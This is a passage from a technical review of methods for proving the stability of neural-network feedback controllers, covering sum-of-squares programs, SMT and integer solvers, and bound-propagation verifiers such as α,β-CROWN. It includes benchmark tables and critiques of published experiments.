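Korda kept every polynomial at degree two. He tested random linear plants with as many inputs as states, controlled by random ReLU networks. The solver took the following times on a laptop for networks with one hidden layer:

| States | 10 neurons | 100 neurons | 200 neurons | 500 neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.6 s | 1.2 s | 3.9 s | 59 s |
| 20 | 0.9 s | 11 s | 32 s | – |
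| 30 | 1.4 s | 15 s | 59 s | – |
| 50 | 46 s | – | – | – |

A dash means the toolbox needed more than two hours to translate the problem into a semidefinite program. The times shown exclude this translation. Depth was less of an obstacle, and the solver took 16 seconds with 10 states and 30 layers of 20 neurons.

The search succeeded for every stable loop and failed for every unstable one. This is striking because the problem is undecidable, and Korda suggests that worst-case theory may be the wrong guide here. But his networks had no biases, so scaling the state by a positive number scales the next state by the same number. Local and global stability are therefore equivalent, which isn't true of most trained controllers. Korda also notes that the certificates hold only up to the solver's floating-point error.

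Newton and Papachristodoulou (2022), in *Stability of Non-linear Neural Feedback Loops using Sum of Squares*, worked with nonlinear plants in continuous time, and with much smaller networks. Their first plant was a Duffing oscillator, a spring whose force includes a cubic term:

ż₁ = z₂,  ż₂ = −z₁ − z₂ − z₁³ + u.

The controller had two layers of two ReLU neurons. A Lyapunov function of degree four proved that the closed loop is stable from every starting state. Replacing the cubic term with a sector bound limited the proof of stability to a circle of radius 0.2. With the discrete-time conditions, the program became too large to prove global stability. The oscillator is stable without any controller, so this example mainly shows the benefit of treating the plant's nonlinearity exactly.

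Their second plant had three states and was unstable without control:

ż₁ = −z₁ + z₂ − z₃,  ż₂ = −z₁(z₃ + 1) − z₂,  ż₃ = −z₁ + u.

The controller had five layers of five tanh neurons, described by sector and slope bounds. The search for a quadratic V on a cube with sides of length six gave a certified region that was a good approximation of the true region of attraction, found by exhaustive search.

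The third example was an inverted pendulum with a controller of the same size. Using a V of degree four on the box |θ| ≤ 0.3 and |ω| ≤ 1.4, Newton and Papachristodoulou certified a significantly larger region than an earlier method based on more elaborate quadratic constraints. They also tried Korda's method and Yin, Seiler and Arcak's on this pendulum, but found no certificate with either. With a quadratic V and a smaller box, |θ| ≤ 0.1 and |ω| ≤ 0.3, they proved stability for every pendulum length between 0.2 and 0.8 metres. They don't give solve times for any of these examples.

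### A valid solution for an unstable system

For a local stability proof, the search requires V to decrease only on a chosen region. *Improved Sum-of-Squares Stability Verification of Neural-Network-Based Controllers* (Detailleur, Ducard and Onder, 2025) shows that the resulting semidefinite program can have a solution even when the system is unstable.

Their system is x⁺ = 2x, which doubles the state at each step. The region is |x| ≤ ½, and

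V = (x − 2)²(x + 2)²/5.

V is never negative, and V(x) − V(2x) = 4.8x² − 3x⁴. The program asks for this to be at least x² throughout the region. With x⁴ as the multiplier for the region, the expression that must be SOS is

V(x) − V(2x) − x² − x⁴(¼ − x²) = (x³ − 1.625x)² + 1.159375x².

This solution satisfies every condition of the program in exact arithmetic. The checks in the previous section would not reject it, because it contains no numerical error. The problem is that the conditions are too weak. V has a local maximum of 3.2 at the equilibrium and drops to about 2.8 at the edge of the region, so it decreases because the state is moving away from the equilibrium.

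The program only requires V to be nonnegative, not to have its minimum at the equilibrium. This is enough for a global proof, because V falls by at least ‖x‖² at every step and never drops below zero. The values of ‖x‖² along a trajectory therefore have a finite sum, and the state must tend to zero. It is not enough for a local proof, where V is only guaranteed to fall while the state stays in the region. The state can leave the region, as it does when the system starts at x = 0.1 and moves to 0.2, 0.4 and then 0.8, which is outside.

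The usual remedy is a second semidefinite program that looks for the largest γ such that the sublevel set V ≤ γ fits inside the region. The user then checks that V(0) < γ. If so, no trajectory can leave the sublevel set, and the argument for global stability works within it. In the example, V is zero at x = 2 and x = −2, so for any γ ≥ 0 the sublevel set contains states outside the region. A negative γ gives an empty set, which trivially fits, but V(0) < γ is false. The false certificate therefore fails this test.

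Earlier local analyses also restricted V to a form such as xᵀPx with P positive definite, which always has its minimum at the equilibrium. This restriction excludes many useful functions. In addition, the first program does not optimize for a large certified region. Detailleur and colleagues propose two alternatives.

The first is a wider family of functions that still have their minimum at the equilibrium. For example, if the network contains the neuron y = ReLU(x₁ − 1), V can include the term qy with q ≥ 0. This term is zero near the equilibrium and positive once x₁ exceeds 1, so V can have a different shape where the neuron is active. Finding γ still requires the second program.

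The second alternative makes the region an unknown. The program requires that the successor of every state in the region also lies in the region, which rules out |x| ≤ ½ for x⁺ = 2x. V can then be any function the original program allows, and the program certifies the region directly. The drawback is that the problem becomes bilinear. Detailleur and colleagues solve it by alternation, starting from a small ellipsoid derived from the linear part of the closed loop. The region never shrinks between rounds.

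They tested this on the plant

x₁⁺ = x₁ + 0.1x₂,  x₂⁺ = 1.05x₂ + 0.1 sat(u),

where sat limits the input to between −1 and 1. No controller can stabilise it from everywhere, because once |x₂| reaches 2 the input is too weak to bring it back. The network had two hidden layers of five ReLU neurons, plus two more neurons to impose the input limits. They trained it on 62,500 samples to imitate model predictive control, a method that chooses each input by optimising over the next several steps.

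A full degree-six condition for this loop would have 30 variables and a Gram matrix with 5,456 rows, so the paper uses a sparse selection of monomials. The algorithm stopped after seven iterations, when the solver reported that one of the programs was infeasible at its numerical tolerance. The certified region was smaller than the set of states from which the original predictive controller can operate, but included some states outside it. The paper reports no solve times, so the example shows that the method works on a 12-neuron network but not how it scales.

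### Which plants and activations fit

The exact description requires the plant to be polynomial, or an engineer to recast it with extra variables and polynomial constraints. Trigonometric terms are the most common difficulty, because almost any machine with a rotating joint has them. Newton and Papachristodoulou's pendulum example introduces the variable z₃ = θ − sin θ, which makes the plant linear, and bounds z₃ with a sector. For |θ| up to 0.3, about 17 degrees, z₃ lies between 0 and 0.015θ, so the bound adds very little conservatism. For |θ| up to 90 degrees, the upper slope would be 0.36, and the certificate would have to cover a much wider range of plants.

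An exact alternative is to use s = sin θ and c = cos θ as states, which gives the polynomial equations ṡ = cω, ċ = −sω and s² + c² = 1. But if the network takes θ as an input, as the two-neuron pendulum controller does, both θ and s appear in the problem, and no polynomial equation connects them. The user has to bound the relation between them or train a controller that takes s and c as inputs. A Taylor polynomial for sin θ also makes the plant polynomial, but the proof then applies only to the approximate plant unless the model includes the approximation error.

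Activation functions cause the same problem. Neither tanh nor softplus, a smooth version of ReLU, satisfies any polynomial equation, so existing networks that use them need bounds on these functions. Several researchers have proposed replacing the functions before training. In *Rational Neural Network Controllers*, Newton and Papachristodoulou (2023) suggest replacing tanh with y = 4v/(v² + 4), which the single equation y(v² + 4) = 4v describes exactly. This function follows tanh fairly closely for small inputs, but it peaks at v = 2 and then falls back towards zero, whereas tanh levels off at 1. Detailleur and colleagues use cv/√(1 + c²v²), which does level off. They replace softplus with the positive solution of y(y − v) = c, which is the ReLU equation with a positive constant c in place of zero.

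These functions can also describe parts of the plant. Detailleur and colleagues analysed a mass on a spring with a damping force that levels off at high speed. They treated the damper as an extra neuron and found a V of degree four that proves global stability. They discretised time with a rule in which the next state appears on both sides of the equation, and the exact description includes this equation as another constraint. The proof applies to the discretised system, which only approximates the continuous one.

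The printed V also has linear terms with coefficients of around 10⁻⁷. Taken literally, it is slightly negative at some states about 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ from the equilibrium. This doesn't matter in practice, but leaving out the constant monomial would have prevented this kind of solver error.

### Tighter relaxations and larger solvers

Research on verifying networks by themselves, without a plant, aims to bound a network's output over a given set of inputs. It has produced tighter semidefinite relaxations and faster ways to solve them. *(DNN)^2* (Zhang, Papalia and colleagues, 2026) writes each neuron's input as a difference p − m, where p and m are nonnegative and pm = 0, so that p is the ReLU output. It then collects all products of pairs of variables in a matrix Z.

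The standard relaxation requires Z to have no negative eigenvalue. The doubly non-negative relaxation also requires every entry of Z to be nonnegative, which holds because each entry is a product of nonnegative numbers. The proof for the loop that halves its state used this kind of fact, since y₁ − x and y₂ + x are the m variables of its two neurons. Zhang and colleagues cite earlier tests by Brown and colleagues in which leaving out the entrywise constraints produced relative errors between 10² and 10⁴. A stricter condition, complete positivity, makes the bound exact but is NP-hard to work with.

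The number of entries in Z grows as the square of the number of neurons, so interior-point solvers soon become too slow. The low-rank Burer–Monteiro factorisation replaces Z with YYᵀ, where Y has only a few columns. If Y has 200 rows and two columns, the problem has 400 unknowns instead of 20,100. But the problem is no longer convex, so a solver can stop at a local minimum above the global one. Using this value as a lower bound on the network's output could lead to approval of an unsafe network, so the method needs a separate proof that the minimum is global.

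Researchers first applied this factorisation to the standard relaxation when checking whether small changes to an input can fool a classifier. *On the Tightness of Semidefinite Relaxations for Certifying Robustness to Adversarial Examples* (2020) reports that when the factor had two columns, an ordinary local solver consistently reached the global minimum if the relaxation was tight. *Tight Certification of Adversarially Trained Neural Networks via Nonconvex Low-Rank Semidefinite Relaxations* (2022) derives a guaranteed lower bound from a local solution that meets a technical condition on the activations.

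Global optimality is harder to certify for the doubly non-negative version. The proof builds a matrix from Lagrange multipliers, which measure how strongly each constraint affects the optimum, and requires that the matrix have no negative eigenvalue. With the extra constraints, many sets of multipliers are valid for the same solution, and the solver may return a set that fails this test even though the solution is globally optimal. Zhang and colleagues therefore search the valid sets for one that makes the smallest eigenvalue as large as possible.

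In tests on 100 ReLU networks, the method's bounds matched those from exact integer programming in 95% of instances. Its solve time grew roughly in proportion to network size, whereas an interior-point solver's time grew with the cube of network size. This is strong evidence that semidefinite relaxations can be tight and reasonably fast, but the tests covered networks alone, not closed loops.

For a linear plant and a fixed quadratic V, the change in V over one step is a linear function of the entries of Z, so the same relaxation could in principle check that V decreases. But the low-rank method would need V in advance, so another method would have to find it first.

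## Experiments that train a certificate and check it with a logic or integer solver

Training V as a neural network and checking it with a separate solver avoids the polynomial restriction of sum-of-squares programming. The plant can then contain sines and other non-polynomial terms, as long as the solver supports them.

### The train-and-check loop

Training needs a loss, a number that measures how badly a candidate violates the conditions. Chang and colleagues sample N states and minimise

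(1/N) Σ [max(0, −V(xᵢ)) + max(0, V̇(xᵢ))] + V(0)².

The sum penalises samples where V is negative or rising, and the last term penalises a nonzero V at the equilibrium. Gradient descent can adjust the controller along with V, whereas searching for both would make an SOS program bilinear. Every valid Lyapunov function has zero loss, but so does the function that is zero everywhere. *Formal Synthesis of Lyapunov Neural Networks*, by Abate, Ahmed and colleagues, avoids this by penalising any sample where V is below 0.01 or V̇ is above −0.01.

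The rest of the loop is simple:

1. Train V on the samples.
2. Have the solver search the whole region for a state that violates the conditions.
3. If it finds one, add that state to the samples and train again. Abate and colleagues also add 20 random states near it, so that V doesn't merely bend around a single point.
4. If the solver proves that no such state exists, stop.

Abate and colleagues demonstrate this on ẋ = −x + xy, ẏ = −y, which has no polynomial Lyapunov function for the whole plane. On a disc of radius 100, a network of two squaring neurons, which is a quadratic V, passed the check after two counterexamples. It is easy to confirm by hand that a valid quadratic exists. For V = x² + 2500y²,

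V̇ = −2x²(1 − y) − 5000y²,

which is negative everywhere on the disc except at the origin. But the largest sublevel set of this V inside the disc is an ellipse that reaches 100 along the x-axis and only 2 along the y-axis, so it covers 2% of the disc. The radius on which the conditions hold can therefore greatly overstate the certified region of attraction.

Since the guarantee depends only on the final check, unreliable training affects the running time but not safety. In *Fossil 2.0*, Edwards, Peruffo and Abate (2023) ran one three-state problem ten times from different random starts, and each run took between 1.3 and 312 seconds. Training took at most 0.04 seconds in any run, so some candidates were evidently much harder to check than others.

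The loop may also never end. The introductory example for Fossil is the system ẋ = y − x³, ẏ = −x, with a network that can represent only quadratic functions. The system is stable, and V = x² + y² gives V̇ = −2x⁴, which is zero along the line x = 0, so V fails the strict condition. No other quadratic works either, because the system is almost a rotation near the origin, and any quadratic that isn't a multiple of x² + y² rises somewhere during the rotation. The solver therefore finds a counterexample in every round until the loop reaches its limit.

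Some researchers build part of the conditions into the network. *PolarNet* (2026) lists several designs that make V positive by construction, which removes one term from the loss. *Lyapunov Stability Learning with Nonlinear Control via Inductive Biases* adds a term to V that is meant to be positive everywhere except at the equilibrium, but the printed formula squares the sum of the state's deviations instead of summing their squares, so the term is also zero at other points, such as θ = 1, ω = −1.

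### What an answer from a logic solver means

An SMT solver (the letters stand for "satisfiability modulo theories") determines whether any values of the variables satisfy a logical formula. To check V, the user enters the negation of Lyapunov's conditions:

x is in the region, x ≠ 0, and either V(x) ≤ 0 or V̇(x) ≥ 0.

If no state satisfies this formula, V is valid. When V and the dynamics are polynomials, solvers such as Z3 can in principle decide exactly whether such a state exists, so the user can trust either answer.

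No algorithm can decide every formula that contains sines. The solver dReal, which also handles tanh, gets around this by accepting a small error δ. It uses interval arithmetic to enclose the possible values of each expression over a box of states, discards boxes where the formula can't hold, and splits the rest. It then gives one of two answers:

- "Unsatisfiable" means that the original formula has no solution. This is a proof, whatever the value of δ.
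- "δ-satisfiable" means that some state satisfies a version of the formula in which every inequality is loosened by δ. That state may or may not violate the original conditions.

For instance, V = x² is a valid Lyapunov function for ẋ = −x, with V̇ = −2x². The loosened condition is −2x² ≥ −δ, which holds whenever x² ≤ δ/2. With δ = 0.01, dReal can report a possible violation up to about 0.07 from the equilibrium, although no real violation exists. Chang and colleagues point out that adding spurious counterexamples to the training data does no harm. But there will always be another one near the equilibrium, so the loop can't finish. Chang and colleagues therefore add the requirement Σxᵢ² ≥ ε to the formula, which excludes a ball of radius √ε, and keep δ much smaller than ε.

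### The 2019 experiments

Chang and colleagues first presented their method at NeurIPS in 2019. Their Lyapunov functions were networks with two tanh layers. The controllers were almost always linear, and training started from the gains of a linear-quadratic regulator (LQR). The experiments therefore tested neural certificates much more than neural controllers.

| System | States | Training | Checking | Radius of excluded ball |
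|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inverted pendulum | 2 | 25.5 s | 0.6 s | 0.2 |
| Vehicle following a path | 2 | 36.3 s | 0.2 s | 0.1 |
| Ducted fan (a hovering aircraft) | 6 | 1,455 s | 51 s | 0.1 |
| Balancing a multi-link robot | 6 or 4 | 6,000 s | 458 s | 0.1 |

The size of the last system is unclear. The 2019 paper describes a humanoid modelled as three links, which has six states, and the 2020 revision describes a two-link robot, which has four, but both report the same times. Chang and colleagues also relaxed the conditions slightly for this system and the ducted fan, so they proved the original conditions only for the two-state systems.

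They report that their method enlarged the region of attraction by 300% to 600% compared with LQR. For the pendulum, they proved the neural V valid on a disc of radius 6. The SOS region was an ellipse with diameters of 1.75 and 1.2, and the LQR region had diameters of 6 and 0.1.

The SOS baseline may not have been fair. Chang and colleagues write that the pendulum was the only system for which the SOS function passed dReal's check, but also that many trajectories starting in the SOS region escape. These statements can't both be true of the same function, region and controller, because no trajectory leaves a sublevel set on which V decreases. They may have drawn the region at too high a level, or simulated a different controller from the one the SOS function was for. *Lyapunov-Net* (2021) nevertheless cites this result as a case where SOS methods produced incorrect regions.

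The main text doesn't state the degree of the SOS polynomials or whether Chang and colleagues padded the solver's output to leave room for numerical error. Without padding, a good SOS certificate can narrowly fail a strict check. A "δ-satisfiable" answer from dReal also doesn't prove that a function is invalid, so some of the SOS functions that failed may have been valid. Chang and colleagues also write that LQR gives a larger region than SOS if one ignores the linearisation error, but according to the printed diameters, the LQR region has less than a third of the area of the SOS region.

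The pendulum is also a poor test if, as the paper suggests, its controller is linear and has no torque limit. With u = −k₁θ − k₂ω, any gains that make the linear part of the closed loop stable satisfy k₁ > mgL and k₂ > −b. The function

V = ½mL²ω² + ½k₁θ² − mgL(1 − cos θ)

is then positive everywhere except at the equilibrium, and V̇ = −(b + k₂)ω². The pendulum can't remain at ω = 0 unless it is upright, so it returns from every starting state. The true region of attraction would be the whole plane, and all three methods would have certified only a small part of it.

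Later work doesn't settle the comparison. *Lyapunov-Net* also reports a larger region than SOS on an inverted pendulum, but with a linear controller chosen so that SOS could analyse it. Newton and Papachristodoulou showed that SOS can certify a pendulum with a five-layer tanh controller, though only on a small box. That problem is harder than any the 2019 baseline was applied to. The 2019 experiments are good evidence that the loop works on systems with two states, but weak evidence that it outperforms a well-tuned SOS search.

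### Fossil

Abate and colleagues used Z3 and squaring neurons, so their checks are exact and needn't exclude a ball around the origin. For the two-state system with the term xy, a run with two neurons and a disc of radius 10 took 0.06 seconds, while one with 200 neurons and a radius of 500 took 372 seconds. Adding a second hidden layer of squaring neurons makes the Lyapunov function V a polynomial of degree four. Fourteen of the 15 runs with two hidden layers and a radius of 100 or more timed out.

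The software tool Fossil grew out of this work. Version 2.0 can use the SMT solvers Z3, dReal and CVC5, and can train a controller and a certificate together. It also covers properties other than stability, such as reaching a target while avoiding unsafe states. Edwards and colleagues ran it ten times on each of 17 benchmarks. All ten runs succeeded on 12 of them, and the lowest success rate on any benchmark was 70%.

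The benchmarks are small, however. The largest has eight states and took 124 seconds on average, but it has no controller, and its barrier function is linear. The benchmarks with a controller have at most three states, and each controller has one hidden layer of fewer than ten neurons. In a separate case study, Fossil took 50 seconds to find a linear controller and two neural certificates for an inverted pendulum. This pendulum has two inputs, one of which changes the angle directly, so it is much easier to control than one with a motor at the pivot.

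### Encoding ReLUs for an integer solver

Mixed-integer programming optimises a linear objective subject to linear constraints, with some variables restricted to whole numbers. It can represent a ReLU network exactly. Let v be a neuron's input and y its output, and suppose that v always lies between l and u, with l < 0 < u. One binary variable β and four inequalities describe the neuron:

y ≥ 0,  y ≥ v,  y ≤ uβ,  y ≤ v − l(1 − β).

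If β = 1, the second and fourth inequalities force y to equal v, which must then be nonnegative. If β = 0, the first and third force y to be zero, and v can't be positive. A neuron whose input never changes sign needs no binary variable.

The solver first lets each β take any value between 0 and 1, which gives a linear program whose optimum bounds the true optimum. It then fixes the binary variables one at a time and drops every branch whose bound rules out a violation. Loose values of l and u make this much slower. For example, at v = 0 the true output is 0, but the relaxed constraints allow y to reach ½ if l = −1 and u = 1, and 5 if l = −10 and u = 10.

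Hongkai Dai and colleagues applied this encoding in discrete time in *Lyapunov-stable neural-network control*. They used networks for the plant, the controller and V, all with a variant of ReLU that has a small positive slope for negative inputs. The change in V over one step is then piecewise linear, and the solver can maximise it to find the worst violation, whereas an SMT solver returns any violation. A ReLU network is usually linear near the equilibrium, so it is negative on one side of it. V therefore also includes |R(x − x*)|₁, the sum of the absolute values of the entries of R(x − x*), where x* is the equilibrium and R is a trained matrix.

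They compared adding the solver's counterexamples to the training set, as above, with using gradient descent to reduce the worst violation directly. With the binary variables fixed at their optimal values, the worst violation is an explicit function of the network weights, so its gradient is easy to compute. The neuron counts below include V's neurons twice, because the condition compares V's values at two consecutive states.

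| System | States | Neurons in the decrease condition | Adding counterexamples | Reducing the worst violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 2 | 46 | 8.4 s | 224 s |
| Drone moving in a vertical plane | 6 | 72 | 948 s | 1,005 s |
| Drone in three dimensions | 12 | 116 | no result after 5 days | 65.7 hours |

These are averages for fairly small regions. On larger regions, the pendulum took up to three hours and the planar drone a day. Dai and colleagues suspect that adding counterexamples failed on the largest system because a limited number of samples can't cover twelve dimensions, but they call the comparison inconclusive.

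In 10,000 simulations of the planar drone with its original equations of motion, the neural controller reached the goal 9,996 times and an LQR controller reached it 8,078 times. Many of the LQR controller's failures occurred because its design ignores the limits on thrust.

However, the proofs apply only to the network that approximates the plant. For the three-dimensional drone, this network had a mean squared error of about 10⁻⁴, a hundred times larger than in the other examples, and a more accurate network would have been too large for the solver. When Dai and colleagues simulated the original equations, the drone always reached the goal eventually, but V sometimes rose along a trajectory, so it is not a valid Lyapunov function for those equations.

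A margin in the decrease condition can cover such errors. For continuous time, *Lyapunov Stability Learning with Nonlinear Control via Inductive Biases* requires V̇ < −b on the learned model, with

b ≥ M(K₁τ + e + K₂τ).

Here M bounds the gradient of V, e bounds the model's error at the sampled states, and τ is the spacing between samples. K₁ and K₂ bound how quickly the true and learned dynamics can change with the state. The bracket bounds the model's error at any unsampled state, and multiplying it by M bounds the effect of that error on V̇. A low average error isn't enough, because e has to hold at every sample.

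### The gap at the equilibrium

V̇ is zero at the equilibrium, so it can't be negative by a fixed margin there, and dReal's tolerance causes the same problem. Checkers that need a margin or tolerance therefore exclude a small ball around the equilibrium. The proof then shows that every trajectory from the certified set reaches the ball, but not that it stays there or converges to the equilibrium. The system might oscillate around the equilibrium forever.

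Li, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *Two-Stage Learning of Stabilizing Neural Controllers via Zubov Sampling*, exclude a small sublevel set of V, rather than a ball, from verification. Because V decreases along trajectories at the set's boundary, a trajectory that enters the set can't leave. This is enough for most practical purposes, but it doesn't prove asymptotic stability.

A quadratic function can close the gap. Near the equilibrium, write the closed loop as ẋ = Ax + w(x), where A describes the linear part and the remainder satisfies ‖w(x)‖ ≤ C‖x‖². The proof has four steps:

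1. Solve the linear equations AᵀP + PA = −I for P. If the linear part is stable, P has only positive eigenvalues. Let p be the largest.
2. For V₀ = xᵀPx, the rate of change is −‖x‖² + 2xᵀPw(x), which is at most −‖x‖²(1 − 2Cp‖x‖). So V₀ falls wherever 0 < ‖x‖ < 1/(2Cp).
3. Choose a level c such that the ellipsoid V₀ ≤ c lies within that distance of the equilibrium.
4. Check that the excluded ball, of radius r, fits inside the ellipsoid. It does if pr² ≤ c.

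The neural V then brings every trajectory to the ball, and V₀ brings it from there to the equilibrium.

For the two-neuron pendulum from the first section, V₀ = (3/2)θ² + θω + ω² solves the equations in step 1. On the set V₀ ≤ 0.08, the torque stays below its limit and the remainder changes V̇₀ by at most θ²/40, so V₀ decreases everywhere except at the equilibrium. The largest eigenvalue of P is about 1.81, so every state within 0.2 of the equilibrium has V₀ ≤ 0.073 and lies in this set. V₀ can therefore serve as the certificate inside an excluded ball of radius 0.2, the size Chang and colleagues left out for their pendulum.

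*Neural Lyapunov Control of Unknown Nonlinear Systems with Stability Guarantees* (2022) combines the two functions this way. It uses an SMT solver to verify the neural V outside the ball, and its theorem assumes that a quadratic Lyapunov function exists near the origin. The repair isn't always available. If a ReLU in the controller switches exactly at the equilibrium, the closed loop generally has no single linearization there, and a system that converges more slowly than exponentially has no suitable P.

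### Where these checkers stop scaling

Interval arithmetic treats every occurrence of a variable as independent. For x between 0 and 1, it bounds x − x between −1 and 1, although the true value is always 0. The formula for V̇ contains each state many times, so dReal has to split the region into small boxes before its bounds become useful. With ten pieces per axis, six states require a million boxes and twelve states require a trillion. The difficulty of integer programming depends more on the number of neurons. The condition for the three-dimensional drone has up to 2¹¹⁶ combinations of active and inactive neurons, and it was solvable only because the solver can discard most of them in large groups.

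In these experiments, dReal handled systems with up to six states using relaxed conditions, Fossil handled up to eight with a linear barrier function, and integer programming handled up to twelve with a rough model of the plant. In their 2026 tutorial, Li and colleagues write that such solvers scale poorly because they have limited ability to use graphics processors and run in parallel.

Recent progress has come mainly from replacing the solver. Li, Zhong and colleagues (2025) check continuous-time conditions with bound propagation, which propagates guaranteed linear bounds through the network. They report that this method was 40 to 10,000 times faster than dReal on the systems they could verify. They also found that adding counterexamples works poorly unless training starts from a controller that almost works, because otherwise new counterexamples accumulate faster than training can remove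 them.

*LLM2Cert* (2026) uses a language model to propose the certificate and an SMT solver or the proof language Lean to check it.

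## Experiments with bound propagation and branch-and-bound

Unlike logic and integer solvers, bound propagation uses a neural network's layered structure and runs well on graphics processors (GPUs). It computes guaranteed bounds on a network's output in about the time it takes to compute one gradient in training. Branch-and-bound splits the region wherever those bounds are too loose. Most of the experiments in this section use α,β-CROWN, a verifier whose development Huan Zhang leads at the University of Illinois.

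### How α,β-CROWN bounds a closed loop

The verifier works on a computation graph, which breaks a function into elementary operations such as additions, products, sines and ReLUs. For a discrete-time Lyapunov condition, the graph computes the control input and the next state F(x) from a state x, then compares V(F(x)) with V(x). The plant, controller and certificate V together form a single function of the state, and the verifier has to prove that this function has the right sign everywhere on a box.

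Each nonlinear operation gets a linear upper bound and a linear lower bound. On the interval [−1, 2], for example, ReLU(x) lies on or below the line (2/3)(x + 1) and on or above any line αx with α between 0 and 1. The upper line is exact at both ends but 2/3 too high at x = 0. Splitting the interval at zero removes this gap, because ReLU(x) is 0 on the left part and x on the right part.

The verifier combines these bounds by working backwards from the output. It writes the output as a linear function of the last layer's neurons and replaces each neuron with its upper or lower line, depending on the sign of its coefficient. It repeats this for each earlier layer until only the state remains. The result is one linear function that bounds the whole graph on the box and takes its extreme values at corners.

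The loop x⁺ = 1.5x − ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), which the sector bounds failed to prove stable, shows how well this can work. The loop halves the state, so on the box [−1, 2] the next state lies between −0.5 and 1. Interval arithmetic gives a range from −3.5 to 4. Linear bounds give

x⁺ ≤ 1.5x − αx + (2 − x)/3 = (7/6 − α)x + 2/3.

With α = 0, the right side reaches 3 at x = 2. With α = 1, it reaches only 1, which is exact. A slope of 5/6 for the second neuron gives the best lower bound, −2/3.

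The α in the verifier's name refers to these slopes, which the verifier tunes by gradient ascent to tighten the final bound. A badly chosen slope loosens the bound but does not invalidate it. The β parameters are used when the verifier splits on a neuron by fixing it as active or inactive. This adds a constraint on the neuron's input, and β is the Lagrange multiplier that weights the constraint in the bound. Most Lyapunov experiments have few state variables, so they split the box of states instead and have no such constraints.

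If the bound on a box is inconclusive, the verifier cuts the box in two and bounds each half. In their tutorial, Li and colleagues describe cutting the longest side as the simplest rule, but they often prefer to cut the side with the largest |aᵢ|(uᵢ − lᵢ), where aᵢ is the coefficient of state variable i in the linear bound and uᵢ − lᵢ is the width of the box in that direction. A GPU can process tens of thousands of boxes at once. The verifier also uses gradients to search for states that violate the condition, since a single violation ends the check.

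The theorem behind these bounds assumes exact arithmetic, but α,β-CROWN runs in 32-bit or 64-bit floating point, according to its developers' description in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner et al., 2025).

### The Lyapunov condition on a box

α,β-CROWN checks conditions on boxes, whereas a certified region is usually a sublevel set of V. The discrete-time condition from the first section deals with this mismatch. For a box B, a level ρ and a constant κ > 0, every x in B must satisfy

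V(x) ≥ ρ, or both F(x) ∈ B and V(F(x)) ≤ (1 − κ)V(x).

The verifier splits this condition into separate requirements, one for the decrease in V and one for each side of the box that the next state must stay inside. A plant with two state variables therefore has five requirements. A small box passes a requirement once the bounds prove either the requirement or V(x) ≥ ρ throughout the small box. Bisection then finds the largest ρ that passes.

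The loop that halves its state can be verified with V = |x| on B = [−1, 2]. Since |x| is ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), splitting the box at zero makes every operation linear, and V(F(x)) = ½V(x) on both halves. Two boxes are enough to prove the condition for any κ up to ½. The level ρ can be 3, which certifies all of B. Earlier methods used the largest sublevel set that fits inside B, which is only |x| < 1.

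Those methods also required V to fall throughout B, even at states they did not certify. *Lyapunov-stable Neural Control for State and Output Feedback* reports that this requirement made a planar drone impossible to verify, because a gradient-based search always found violations during training. Requiring V to fall only where V < ρ solved the problem.

Bound propagation doesn't require polynomials, only linear bounds on each operation that are easy to compute. α,β-CROWN has these bounds for sines, tanh, exponentials, division and many other operations. In one of the 2024 experiments, a drone measures distances with six lidar rays. Each reading is the height divided by the cosine of the ray's angle, limited to between 0 and 5 metres. The paper says that SOS methods can't handle this function, although extra variables could describe the readings with polynomial constraints. However, the controller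 also takes an estimate of the drone's tilt as an input, which causes the same problem for SOS as the pendulum's angle.

The check can still be slightly weaker than the theorem. The tutorial's sample code uses κ = 0.1 and accepts V(F(x)) − 0.9V(x) < 10⁻⁶. As long as the state stays in the box, this proves that V falls wherever it is above 10⁻⁵ and stays below 10⁻⁵ once it gets there. It doesn't prove that the system converges to the equilibrium itself.

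### The 2024 experiments and certified training

The 2024 experiments used small networks. The pendulum's controller had four layers of eight neurons, and its V had layers of 16, 16 and 8. The drone controllers had two layers of eight neurons, and V was quadratic. In two experiments, the controller received only sensor readings, so another network, called an observer, estimated the state. The estimation error was then included in the state, which doubled its dimension.

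Training searched for individual violating states and adjusted the networks to remove them. It also penalised large weights to make verification easier. Shi, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Certified Training with Branch-and-Bound for Lyapunov-stable Neural Control*, went further and trained the networks on the verifier's bounds. Their method, CT-BaB, minimises an upper bound on the worst violation in each box. This is possible because the bounds are differentiable functions of the network weights.

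A single bound on the whole region would be far too loose to train on, so CT-BaB starts with tens of thousands of boxes and splits the unverified ones after each pass through the data. For the planar drone, the number of boxes grew from 46,336 to 29 million. An extra term in the loss penalises V if too few random states have V < ρ. Without it, training could satisfy the condition by making V large almost everywhere, which would leave almost nothing certified.

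The table compares the two methods. Region sizes are volumes in the units of each system's state variables, and the last column is the share of the box that CT-BaB certified.

| System | Dimensions | 2024 method: time, region | CT-BaB: time, region | Share of box |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum, strong motor | 2 | 33 s, 239 | 1.8 s, 505 | 88% |
| Vehicle following a path, looser steering limit | 2 | 39 s, 18.3 | 3.0 s, 20.8 | 58% |
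| Pendulum, angle sensor only | 4 | 94 s, 6.26 | 5.3 s, 12.2 | 52% |
| Cart-pole (a pendulum on a cart) | 4 | – | 2.7 s, 1.35 | 8% |
| Planar vertical take-off aircraft | 6 | – | 16 s, 47.0 | 0.9% |
| Planar drone | 6 | 1.1 h, 3.29 | 49 s, 54.4 | 1.0% |
| Planar drone with lidar | 8 | 8.9 h, 6.7 × 10⁻⁹ | 0.8 h, 1.1 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.1% |

Volumes can be misleading in high dimensions. The certified region for the lidar drone became 164 times larger, but in eight dimensions this makes it only about 1.9 times as wide in each direction. Its 0.1% share of the box is also better than it seems, because the largest ellipsoid that fits in an eight-dimensional box fills only 1.6% of it. But the box itself is small, allowing the drone to be at most 10 centimetres from its target height and to tilt at most 36 degrees.

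The times for CT-BaB exclude training, which took between two minutes and two hours. They also depend on starting the verifier from the boxes saved during training. Without those boxes, verifying the planar drone took 144 seconds, and the lidar drone was still unverified after 12 hours. Most of the planar drone's speedup from 1.1 hours therefore came from the trained networks, while the lidar drone also needed the boxes.

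### Why training matters so much

Two networks can compute the same function and still be very different to verify. Suppose that a network has two identical neurons whose outputs cancel:

h(x) = 100 ReLU(x) − 100 ReLU(x).

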